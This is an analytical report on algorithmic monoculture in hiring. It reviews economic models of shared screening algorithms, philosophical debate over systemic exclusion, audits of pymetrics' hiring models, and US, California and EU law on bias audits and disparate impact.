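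The people hired do better under monoculture. Anyone above the shared cutoff has offers from both firms and joins the one they prefer. With independent scores, 293 of the 500 get their first choice and the other 207 get their second. Peng and Garg prove that everyone hired under monoculture gets their first choice, however many firms there are.

Monoculture also removes the advantage of sending more applications. Suppose half the applicants apply to both firms and the other half apply only to their favourite. With a shared score, the firms hire 50% of each group, because the second firm evaluates applicants the same way as the first. With independent scores, the cutoff settles at about 0.62, and the firms hire 62% of those who applied twice but only 38% of those who applied once. This difference matters if people who apply more widely are better off. Peng and Garg cite figures from US college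 admissions, where students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

Polyculture is better than monoculture at selecting the best applicants. Suppose Alice's true value is higher than Bob's, and each firm's score is the true value plus an independent error. Getting a job depends on an applicant's highest score at any firm. If very large errors are rare, as with a bell curve, the largest of many errors will be about the same for Alice and Bob, so Alice's highest score will almost always be higher. As the number of firms grows, they therefore come to hire only the best applicants, even though they share no information. Under monoculture, each applicant has a single error, and adding firms does not correct it.

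A shared algorithm makes some strong applicants more likely to get their first-choice job but also more likely to get no job, because a bad score counts against them with every employer that uses the algorithm.

The result about quality depends on how common very large errors are. In follow-up work, Peng and Garg found that if they are common, hiring under polyculture becomes unrelated to applicants' true value as the number of firms grows, because an extreme score from one firm decides who is hired. The result also weakens when applicants send different numbers of applications, because a weaker applicant who applies widely can beat a stronger one who does not.

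They also tested the predictions with models trained on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Five simulated firms with 1,000 places each either shared one model or used five different ones. In 47 of 50 comparisons using Texas data, the firms selected more high earners in total with five different models than with any one of those models shared by all. In California this happened in only 19 of 50 comparisons, though using different models beat the average result from sharing one in 44. Applicants did better by their own preferences when the firms shared a model in all 50 Texas comparisons. Because the data describe incomes rather than job performance, the experiment tests the mechanism but not any real hiring tool.

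### When one group's scores agree more than another's

The total number of unemployed people can stay the same while unemployment shifts from one group to another. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022; latest version December 2025) studies what happens if employers' scores agree more closely for one group than for another. This could happen if a shared data set is more informative about some groups than others.

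In an extreme case, the same two firms fill the 500 jobs from 1,000 applicants split into two equal groups. Each member of group X gets one random score that both firms use, while each member of group Y gets an independent random score at each firm. The cutoff that fills all the jobs is again about 0.62. At each firm, 38% of each group score above it, so the impact ratio is 1. But the same 38% of X pass at both firms, while many members of Y who fail at one firm pass at the other, so 62% of Y find a job and only 38% of X do.

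No fairness test of a single position can detect this disparity, because neither firm treats the groups differently. Castera and colleagues prove more generally that a group's chance of getting no position rises as its own scores become more correlated across firms and falls as other groups' scores do. Differences in correlation can also narrow a gap if the lower-scoring group has the less correlated scores.

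The proof assumes a fixed number of places and cutoffs that fall as correlation rises. The paper proves that cutoffs fall this way with two decision-makers, and with more under certain symmetry conditions, and relies on simulations for other cases. Finding out whether real screening tools agree more about one racial group than another would require data on the same people's scores at several employers, which the model can't replace.

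### How much hiring quality can fall

Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss from a shared ranking could be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) bounds this loss for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. If each firm chooses the ranking that serves it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what it would be under the best assignment of rankings to firms.

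The reason comes from comparing the people hired when firms choose for themselves with those hired under the best assignment. Some people in the best assignment will already have been hired when their assigned firm gets its turn. If they account for at least half of that assignment's value, the firms have obtained at least half. If not, most of the value is in people who are still available, and firms could hire candidates at least as good on average by switching to their assigned rankings. Since no firm gains by switching on its own, the firms must already be doing at least that well in total.

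The bound assumes that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one, however it ranks everyone else. A ranking biased against a group can violate this assumption. If the right order can be as little as half as likely as the wrong one, the guarantee falls from half of the best total to a fifth. With no restriction on errors, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

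Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. A worst-case guarantee of half the potential value is weak reassurance by itself, since a market that lost 40% of that value would satisfy it. The bound also assumes that no hire has a negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model allows for workers who cost more than they produce, and in it a shared algorithm can turn the total value from positive to negative.

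### Competing for the same interviews

In the models so far, a firm that misses its first choice moves on to the next candidate without penalty. Real firms must decide whom to interview before they know who will accept. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) give each firm a limited number of interviews and show all firms the same score for each applicant, which is the applicant's probability of passing an interview.

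Suppose two firms can each interview 200 of 1,000 applicants. Each applicant's score is their chance of passing an interview, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and anyone who passes at one firm also passes at the other. If both firms interview the top 200, about 90% pass and the firms hire 180 people between them. If they divide the top 400, about 80% pass and they hire 320. Neither firm would want to change whom it interviews, because an applicant with a score of 0.6 whom only it interviews gives it a 60% chance of a hire, while even an applicant with a perfect score gives it only a 50% chance if the other firm interviews them too.

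Sharing an algorithm can reduce the number of people hired if firms naively follow its ranking and interview the same applicants. When there are many firms and each can interview very few people, firms that take their competitors' choices into account can together hire nearly N times as many people as naive firms would, where N is the number of firms. But to do this, a firm needs to know whom its competitors are interviewing. Baek and colleagues calculate that a firm would need on the order of hundreds of observations to learn even a simple version of this from its own results, so they recommend that platforms reveal how much competition there is for each applicant. If firms instead keep interviewing until they fill their posts, congestion leads to more interviews but doesn't reduce the number of people hired.

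### The moral case against monoculture

Philosophers' objections to shared algorithms apply even if hiring does not get worse on average. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary decision by one employer is not generally a moral problem, but becomes one when the same arbitrary rule keeps a person out of a large part of the job market. They proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. In the abstract for a talk in MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), Creel adds that human mistakes usually differ, while someone assessed repeatedly by the same model "might be wrongly rejected again and again".

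Creel develops the argument in an unpublished manuscript described in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). The argument draws on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that a social arrangement is wrong if the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. Creel argues that people whom a shared screening tool turns away everywhere could reasonably reject the system if a feasible and cheap alternative would shut out fewer people, not just different ones. Creel's preferred alternative is for each employer to add some randomness to its screening.

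A small amount of randomness could greatly reduce the share of applicants rejected by every employer. Suppose ten employers share a model and each advances the top half of the same applicant pool. Half the applicants never reach a recruiter. Now suppose each employer advances the top 40% and fills the remaining places by its own lottery among everyone else, so that each of the others has a one-in-six chance. The share rejected by all ten falls to 0.6 × (5/6)¹⁰, or about 10%. However, each employer passes over some higher-scoring applicants in favour of lower-scoring ones. How much this lowers the quality of the applicants it advances depends on how well the scores predict performance.

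Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) make a broader case for lotteries in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. Jobs cannot be divided among everyone who deserves one, and it is often unclear who deserves them most. They argue that always giving the job to the highest-scoring applicant ignores the claims of everyone just below, while a lottery can give some weight to each.

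*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument about how many routes to a good life a society offers. It applies the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow places people must pass through to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is strict, meaning that people who fail it are shut out rather than just put at a disadvantage. The standard illustration is a society in which warriors hold all the wealth and a single test at age 16 decides who becomes one. Even if every child trained in the same academy from birth, those with other talents would still have no other route to a good life.

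On this view, a screening model used across an industry is objectionable because it is a severe bottleneck, and it would still be objectionable if it were more accurate or if selection rates were equalised. The remedy is to assess people in several different ways, so that someone whose ability one test misses can qualify through another. The argument's strength depends on how much of a job market one model controls, and the available figures on vendors are not enough to determine that.

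### The reply to the exclusion argument

Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan, who also helped develop the 2021 model, reject most of this case. They say that it mainly matters who gets a job, and that a shared algorithm does not change the number of jobs. They also argue that an applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by the next, because the first firm's hire is no longer available and its runner-up becomes the top candidate.

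Their example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. Nobody knows anything about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. Under monoculture, the firms share one of six possible rankings, and C is jobless in the two that put C last. Under polyculture, each firm has its own ranking, which gives 36 possible pairs. C is jobless in 12 of them, because the first firm ranks someone else on top two-thirds of the time, and the second firm then prefers the other remaining candidate half the time. Every candidate's risk of being jobless is therefore one in three under both systems.

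They extend the reasoning to social groups, arguing that polyculture does not always protect a group, even though one algorithm might seem far more likely to be biased against it than many are. Under polyculture, people can go jobless without being near the bottom of any list. If several firms hire one person each, a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second gets nothing when each firm has a different favourite. Monoculture would be the more dangerous system if every available algorithm put some group at the bottom. If none did, only polyculture could shut out a whole group, through bad luck.

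Hedden and Raghavan add that bias should be easier to find when a single algorithm makes every decision. This is plausible for full monoculture, but less so for a vendor like pymetrics, because an auditor would still have to test its separate models one by one.

#### Chances and repeated rejection

One could still object that monoculture gives some people no chance. With a deterministic shared ranking, a person's chance of a job is either 0 or 1, while independent rankings may give most people a chance somewhere in between. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm can include randomness, and that independent rankings are also deterministic once the hiring order is settled. They also doubt that fairness requires lotteries when some candidates are better qualified. Even if fairness does require them, intermediate chances are not enough to make hiring fair. If two people's fair chances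 were 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first would be closer to fair than tossing a coin.

That comparison assumes that the algorithm accurately distinguishes between the candidates. If its score is mostly noise, it may guarantee a job to the person who should have had a 10% chance, and the coin toss would be fairer.

They make a similar point about people being rejected year after year. An algorithm that responds to new qualifications will change who ranks last. Under monoculture this must change who goes jobless, but under polyculture it may not. Suppose one firm ranks three applicants A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its top choice, so B is left out. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire C and A, and B is left out again.

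#### Effort and gaming

Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether monoculture leaves people too little control over their prospects. When firms use different algorithms, a rejected applicant can learn from the experience and do better at the next firm. A system that scored people once and forwarded the result to other firms would prevent this. They regard such a system as a caricature of monoculture, since a better algorithm would respond to education and other things people can change. But pymetrics came close to it by reusing applicants' stored gameplay for 330 days.

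A single algorithm also gives everyone the same target, which may encourage people to raise their scores without becoming better workers. This can also happen under polyculture, because an applicant might do best by gaming one firm's test. Overall, they find that neither system is consistently better when effort and gaming are considered.

#### What they concede about information

They give more weight to the objection that monoculture wastes information. Independent algorithms identify different good candidates, as in Peng and Garg's model. If a shared algorithm overlooks a type of candidate, firms may never discover the mistake, because none of them hires such people and sees how they perform. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms with independent starting information hired better people over time than firms with a shared starting point, and produced better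 evidence about who the best candidates were.

A proposed remedy is to combine the many algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. If 25 firms each estimate a candidate's value with an independent error of typical size 0.5, the average of their estimates has a typical error of 0.1, and every firm can use it. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, the combined algorithm chose the best candidates, followed closely by separate algorithms, while an ordinary shared algorithm did worse than both. The combined algorithm also chose better candidates in the 200-round simulation.

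Hedden and Raghavan admit that averaging independent judgments may be impractical. Somebody would first have to collect all the data and build all the models, and if the judgments came from hiring managers, asking every manager about every applicant would defeat the purpose of the software. Averaging also helps less if the algorithms make similar mistakes, although the same is true of polyculture. Averaging also doesn't resolve Creel's complaint, because an applicant whom the combined algorithm rates below a common threshold would still be turned away everywhere, though on better evidence.

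### Fixed jobs or a fixed threshold

The claim that monoculture shuts out no additional people depends on the number of places being fixed, which is a reasonable assumption for jobs. If a firm wants ten analysts and the shared algorithm rejects its first choices, it will usually hire others instead of leaving the jobs unfilled. The cutoff falls under monoculture in Peng and Garg's model for this reason.

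A screening threshold need not adjust in this way. For example, pymetrics recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, however many jobs there were. Suppose again that two employers' models each recommend half of their applicants, and that the same 1,000 people apply to both. A shared model leaves 500 of them with no recommendation, and independent models leave 250. These numbers can differ because recommending one person doesn't take a place away from another.

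Now let each employer hire ten people at random from those its model recommends:

| | Shared model | Independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by neither | 500 people, no chance of a job | 250 people, no chance of a job |
| Recommended by one | Nobody | 500 people, about 2% each |
| Recommended by both | 500 people, about 4% each | 250 people, about 4% each |
| Total hired | 20 | 20 |

With independent models, employers consider 250 more people but hire the same number, so the chances of being hired are spread over more applicants. The number hired would differ only if recommended applicants ran short. If each employer wanted 300 people and refused to go below the threshold, employers sharing a model would have 500 applicants for 600 jobs and leave 100 vacant, while employers using independent models could fill all 600.

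Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that a fixed threshold leads to more rejection under monoculture, but they apply the threshold to hiring itself and answer that polyculture would then have more jobs. That answer doesn't carry over to screening, where more people can pass without any new jobs. They study firms that rank everyone and hire from the top, reasoning that if this extreme form of monoculture is harmless, milder forms probably are too. But screening by threshold differs from ranking in more than degree. A firm that ranks everyone can fill a vacancy by moving to the next candidate, whereas someone below a fixed threshold stays below it however many other people take jobs elsewhere.

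Another question is whether being considered by a human is worth anything to someone who is not hired. Creel counts only people who reach human review as having had a chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a sports team that misses the playoffs never had a chance at the championship. They allow that passing the screen can encourage an applicant and, if it leads to an interview, provide some practice. They also allow that human consideration might be good in itself. If so, they accept that there may be reason to spread it more evenly. But they think it usually does little for people who get no interview and never learn that they passed.

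The comparison with sport is weaker when a tool reuses old results. A team that misses the playoffs starts the next season level with the others, but an applicant rejected by a shared model gets no fresh start while the stored data last. If such a person passes one of two independent screens instead, their chance rises from zero to 2%, which is a real gain even though someone else's chance falls by the same amount. Whether the exchange is fair depends largely on whether the model was right about them, and Bommasani and colleagues had no data to check that.

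Their evidence of more systemic rejection than the independence baseline predicts comes from the screening stage, so it does not show that pymetrics left more people unemployed. They also calculated what would have happened if applicants had applied to every position. They concluded that people would need to apply widely to be sure of reaching a human, although applying widely would not have helped under full monoculture.

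## What audits of hiring tools report, and what the law asks them to count

Before 2026, most public evidence on whether pymetrics' models selected groups equally came from audits that the company paid for or carried out itself. Three appeared between 2021 and 2023, and all were favourable to the company. None gave a job-by-job count of adverse impact among real applicants, although pymetrics' testing guide described how to make one.

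### A code audit of seven models

In the summer of 2020, four computer scientists at Northeastern University examined the code that pymetrics used to build its models. The company funded the work through a grant to the university, which it paid in full before the team delivered its findings. The contract allowed the team to publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. The full report is Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. The peer-reviewed version, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), has eight authors, four of them pymetrics employees.

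The team received the code for seven finished models. pymetrics chose five at random from recent client projects and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. Only the seventh came with its data, and the team spent most of its time on that one.

pymetrics tested each model for bias before releasing it. It set aside a "bias set" of people who had played the games in the past and had stated their race and gender. The code ran each draft model on this set. If any group's impact ratio was below 0.8, the code kept searching for a model that passed. If it found none, pymetrics released nothing.

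Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the code worked this way and that the models did not use demographic data as an input. They also tried to get a biased model past the test by inventing gameplay data for a client's employees, such as data with too many White men. Each time, the code either failed to produce a model or produced one that passed. A data scientist could in principle have skipped the test, but a colleague had to review a checklist of more than 100 questions before each release.

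The team found one weakness. Black players had more missing data than others, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players, which was the least realistic of the seven methods the team compared. But when the team re-tested the model using better methods, the model still met the four-fifths rule at every cutoff up to 80 on a scale of 100. The team concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

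That conclusion applies to models tested on past players before release. The applicants for a particular job may differ from past players, and a model that selects two groups at equal rates in one population can select them at unequal rates in another. The search for a passing model probably also made the results look better than they were. If the code tries many models on the same bias set and keeps one that passes, that model's good ratio may be partly due to chance. pymetrics re-tested its models each year on real applicants, but the audit did not cover those re-tests. It also did not cover combinations of race and gender, the choice of the four-fifths rule as the standard, or whether the games predict job performance.

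The report also quotes pymetrics' guide to fairness testing, which dates from 2020 or earlier and describes a position-level analysis. Under the guide, the analyst selects the data for one position and location, drops any group that makes up less than 2% of that data, calculates the impact ratios and tests them for significance. The analyst then repeats these steps for every other combination of position and location.

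### The vendor's own averages

pymetrics' researchers later published results for people who had applied for real jobs. Over 18 months in 2019 and 2020, the company had built 60 models for 26 North American employers, and these models had screened about 400,000 candidates. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates compared with White candidates, 0.97 for Hispanic candidates compared with White candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men. The researchers left out any group that made up less than 2% of a job's candidates, so the Black–White figure covers 52 of the 60 models.

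Bommasani and colleagues criticise the study for reporting only results aggregated across positions and employers. This is slightly unfair, because its researchers calculated a ratio for each model before averaging and gave averages for different types of job. But an average can still hide a few very low ratios.

The published standard deviation, 0.10 for the Black–White comparison, allows a rough estimate of how many ratios were low. If the ratios followed a bell curve around 0.93, about 10% of them, or five of the 52, would be below 0.8, though the real distribution may have a different shape. Chance also accounts for some of the spread. At a job with 7,000 candidates of whom 140 are Black, random variation alone would give the ratio a standard deviation of more than 0.08. Still, an average of 0.93 with that much spread is compatible with adverse impact at several jobs.

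The study estimated accuracy by checking whether a model trained on 80% of a client's successful employees could identify the other 20%. It did not track how well new hires performed.

### The 2023 audit for New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. pymetrics, by then part of the assessment company Harver, hired the auditing firm BABL AI for the audit. The entertainment company Paramount, for example, posted BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) on its website.

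pymetrics ran the calculations itself in April 2023, and BABL AI reviewed its methods, documents and samples of its data. The data came from applications made during 2022 to employers with a presence in New York City. An applicant counted as selected if they had a "fit score" of 50 or higher, on a scale from 1 to 100, from the model for the job they had applied for. pymetrics then merged the applicants for all these jobs into one table. The main results by race were:

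| Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 161,030 | 55.4% | 1.000 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 48,690 | 53.8% | 0.971 |
| Asian | 167,715 | 50.8% | 0.917 |
| Black | 55,127 | 50.7% | 0.915 |

In the table split by both race and gender, the lowest ratio was 0.871, for Asian women compared with White women. BABL AI gave the tool a "PASS" on disparate impact, governance and risk assessment.

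BABL AI's criteria allowed a "PASS" with ratios below 0.8 if pymetrics justified them. The audit did not cover age, disability or other protected characteristics, and BABL AI wrote that it did not certify the model as "bias-free". The audit also treated the whole platform as one "model", although each employer and role had its own. Because it reported only merged totals, readers cannot check for cancellation or dilution. Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact at individual positions in pymetrics data that included the same year.

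The calculations also left out 200,486 applicants of unknown race and gender, about three in ten of the total.

### Two anomalies in the published tables

The selection rate was 57.4% for White men and 59.8% for White women, but 55.4% for White applicants overall. An average of two rates cannot be lower than both, so the overall figure must include other applicants who had a much lower rate.

Of the 161,030 White applicants in the table, 88,360 are men and 64,384 are women, which leaves 8,286 of unknown gender. At the published rates, about 50,720 of the men and 38,500 of the women were selected, or 89,220 people. The 55.4% rate for all White applicants gives only about 89,210, which leaves nobody selected among the 8,286. Even with the most favourable rounding, their selection rate was at most 2%.

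The same calculation gives a similar result for the other large groups:

| Group | Applicants of unknown gender | Implied selection rate | Highest rate that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8,286 | about 0% | 2% |
| Asian | 4,791 | under 1% | 4% |
| Black | 4,186 | under 1% | 2% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1,631 | under 1% | 3% |

The tool selected over half of all applicants, so it is unlikely to have rejected nearly all of these 19,000 people because of how they played. A data error, such as counting people without a valid score as rejected, is more likely. Without this group, the selection rates would be about 58.4% for White applicants, 54.8% for Black applicants and 52.3% for Asian applicants. The impact ratio would rise from 0.915 to 0.94 for Black applicants and fall from 0.917 to just under 0.90 for Asian applicants.

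The labels for men and women also appear to be swapped in one of the tables. The gender table lists 197,821 men, but the table by race and gender lists 237,416, even though it leaves out everyone of unknown race. The selection rates also suggest a swap, since they are 56.1% for men and 54.7% for women in the gender table, but 54.7% for men and 56.2% for women when the groups in the other table are combined. The gap is small either way, but a reader cannot tell which gender the tool selected more often.

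Neither anomaly would have moved a main ratio below 0.8. But anyone could have found both by adding up the published numbers, and the auditor had committed to obtaining reasonable assurance that the results were free from material misstatement.

### A later audit of the same tool

BABL AI audited the tool again in July 2025, using applications from 2024. The bank Standard Chartered posted the audit with its own introduction, *Understanding Your Assessment*. Harver ran the calculations this time, and the results again combined all the jobs. White applicants of unknown gender had an implied selection rate of about 60%, so the earlier anomaly did not recur.

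Black applicants had the lowest rate of the four large groups in the 2022 data but the highest in 2024, at 59.0%. White applicants had an impact ratio of 0.967, Hispanic applicants 0.918 and Asian applicants 0.914. The models may have become more favourable to Black applicants. The change could also be a composition effect, if the easier jobs attracted a larger share of Black applicants in 2024.

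In its introduction to the audit, Standard Chartered tells applicants that the results "indicate that our assessments are fair" and labels ratios of 0.9 or more "No Evidence of Bias". But the audit states that it did not certify the model as bias-free, and it gives no separate figures for jobs at the bank.

### What Local Law 144 asks auditors to count

The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions in hiring or promotion. If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it only gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires the auditor to use these rates to calculate separate impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations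 of the two. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

There is no minimum ratio. An employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.5, although doing so might attract a lawsuit.

The rules allow several employers that use the same tool to share one audit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law* (2023), an employer can rely on an audit that uses other employers' historical data if it has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling data makes sense for a small employer, since 20 applicants are too few for a meaningful test.

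But the rules do not require the auditor to publish separate results for each employer or job. In the city's example, an auditor calculates the rates from combined totals, using data that a vendor provides from multiple employers. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the example appears to merge all the data, "blurring distinctions between positions and even employers". They acknowledge that their recommendation to measure adverse impact at each position may contradict this guidance.

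The usefulness of a pooled audit depends on what counts as the same tool. If 50 employers use one model with the same cutoff, combining their applicants at least tests a single procedure. But pymetrics' clients used hundreds of different models, so combining their results tests only the vendor's average performance, which is of little use to someone applying for one job.

The median rule can also miss differences in how a tool scores two groups, because their rates can be similar at the median and very different near the top. Half of the sample scores above the median, but an employer with many applicants might interview only the top 10%. The model that Wilson and colleagues studied most closely met the four-fifths rule at cutoffs up to 80, but not at 90.

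### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each giving the results for one tool and position. The reports came from 31 organisations and covered tools from 22 vendors. The city keeps no public list, so the search took hundreds of hours.

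In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found that 96% of the 386 ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. The first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. If each of 20 ratios in an audit had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

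Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. They often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from a particular employer, even when that employer had posted the audit on its own website. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue tools that contained some identical results. The researchers could not establish the cause in every case, but the reports probably shared some calculations.

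About one in six reports used "test data" instead of records of real applicants, which the rules allow if there are too few records. One auditor produced the scores with a random-number generator. If the sample is large enough, such a test is almost certain to find the groups equal, however the tool treats people.

Missing demographic data was even more common, with the race or sex of some applicants unknown in 83% of the audits. To show how much this could matter, the researchers calculated what would happen if all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group and were either all selected or all rejected. For Black applicants in the 2023 pymetrics audit, the selection rate could then range from 11% to 89%, and the impact ratio from 0.20 to 1.61.

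The truth is unlikely to be at either extreme. Under the extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios in the study could have been below 0.8. That share fell to 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. The 28% figure is also pessimistic, because it still allows for every missing member of a group having been rejected. But applicants who do not state their race may differ from those who do, and an audit that leaves them out cannot measure the difference.

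### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers appear to have published audit reports or the notices that the law requires. Researchers who checked 267 employers found 14 reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. They suspected that employers with favourable results were more likely to publish them, because lawyers might consider breaking the law less risky than publishing unfavourable results that could be used in a discrimination suit. If so, the published audits make hiring tools look better than they are.

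A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough to be covered, and outsiders can rarely check. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Some employers also stopped using such tools, as Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), so they would have no audit to publish.

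The New York State Comptroller reviewed how New York City enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's complaint handling and its inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one possible violation among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

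Stricter enforcement would probably produce more audits, but it would not produce results for individual positions, because an employer can comply fully with an audit that pools data from all its jobs with data from other companies.

### What the federal Guidelines count

In 1978 four US agencies, including the EEOC and the Labor Department, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. Under the Labor Department's version (41 CFR 60-3.15), employers should keep information on adverse impact for each job. If the whole selection process for a job has an adverse impact, the employer should also examine each step. Bommasani and colleagues cite this section when they argue that merging all of a vendor's positions is "an improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of the federal standard.

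If an employer's own figures suggest adverse impact but cover too few people to be reliable, the Guidelines let it consider how the procedure performed over a longer period, or elsewhere when used in the same way in similar circumstances. This is a much narrower use of outside data than New York allows. Two banks that use the same model and cutoff to hire tellers might qualify, but a bank and a warehouse with different models would not.

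The Guidelines also contain a "bottom line" policy. If the process as a whole has no adverse impact on a group, the agencies will usually not take action over a single step. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in 1982.

### Connecticut v. Teal

Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut state agency were working provisionally as supervisors. To keep the positions permanently, they first had to pass a written test, and they failed. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of the 259 White candidates (80%), giving an impact ratio of 0.68.

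Connecticut then promoted 11 of the Black candidates and 35 of the White candidates who had passed. That was 22.9% of the Black candidates who had taken the test and 13.5% of the White candidates, so Black candidates were 1.7 times as likely to be promoted. The state argued that it could not have discriminated, since Black candidates had done better overall.

The Court rejected this defence by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion held that Title VII protects individuals' opportunities to compete for a job. An employer that excluded some Black candidates with a test unrelated to the job could not justify doing so by treating others favourably at a later stage. Connecticut could still try to show that the test was lawful because it measured something the job required.

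Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that the majority had confused two kinds of discrimination. A disparate-impact claim relies on group statistics, so he thought it inconsistent to disregard the group's overall result. He also warned that employers unable to afford validated tests might turn to quotas.

For a vendor like pymetrics, *Teal* most clearly supports testing the screening stage separately from hiring. If a model rejects Black applicants at a much higher rate, an employer cannot excuse this by showing that it later hired a balanced group from those who remained. But Connecticut's test was a strict requirement, while an employer can still interview someone labeled "do not recommend", so a plaintiff would need evidence that the label worked as a barrier in practice.

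*Teal* gives less direct support for testing each position separately. All the candidates wanted the same kind of job from the same employer, so the Court did not need to decide whether results can be pooled across jobs or employers. But its reasoning about individuals also applies here. A Black applicant rejected by a biased finance model gains nothing if a warehouse model favours other Black applicants. The argument against offsetting may be even stronger in this case, because the people who benefit applied for a different job.

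Title VII also generally requires a plaintiff to trace the disparity to a "particular employment practice". If each position has its own model, that model is a natural candidate for the practice, though a court might reasonably examine positions together if they share a model. *Teal* is therefore a good argument against using a pooled result that shows no disparity as a defence, but it does not establish that every position must be analysed separately.

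### Federal enforcement after Executive Order 14281

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC then moved to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Guidelines are unconstitutional, and the EEOC later proposed to withdraw its own version.

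Neither the order nor a withdrawal of the Guidelines would repeal Title VII or overrule *Teal*. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and applicants can still sue. But they would have to sue without the agency's investigators, who can demand records from an employer before any lawsuit. An applicant usually knows only their own result, and without figures for the other applicants, they may never find out that a position shows adverse impact.

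### Mobley v. Workday and vendor liability

Title VII mainly regulates employers, which leaves open whether an applicant can sue the company that built the screening tool. The leading test is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, in which he alleges that its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age-discrimination claim.

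These rulings allowed the claims to proceed but did not decide whether Workday's tools discriminated. In 2026 the judge was also considering whether Workday could be liable under California law, according to HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

If vendors can be liable, plaintiffs and vendors may both have reasons to change how they count results. Thousands of applicants to different employers can sue together more easily if they can point to one practice that affected them all, so plaintiffs may want to treat a vendor's system as a single tool. The vendor has a reason to stress that its clients use different models and settings. But if the pooled figures show no sign of bias, the two sides could switch positions: the vendor would rely on the total, and the plaintiffs would ask for results from individual jobs.

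### California and the European Union

California's rules on automated hiring systems took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to these systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. Employers do not have to commission an audit, but if an applicant sues, the court can consider whether anyone tested the system for bias, and the quality, recency and scope of that testing. An applicant could therefore argue that an audit that pooled several jobs was too broad to show how the system performed for the job in question.

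California's rules can count a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent. The state's Supreme Court had already ruled in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023) that such agents can be directly liable if they have at least five employees. California may therefore offer applicants a clearer route to suing a vendor than federal law does.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers must manage risks and examine their data for possible biases, and employers that use the systems also have duties. The Act does not set an impact ratio or specify whether to calculate results by job, by employer or for the whole system.

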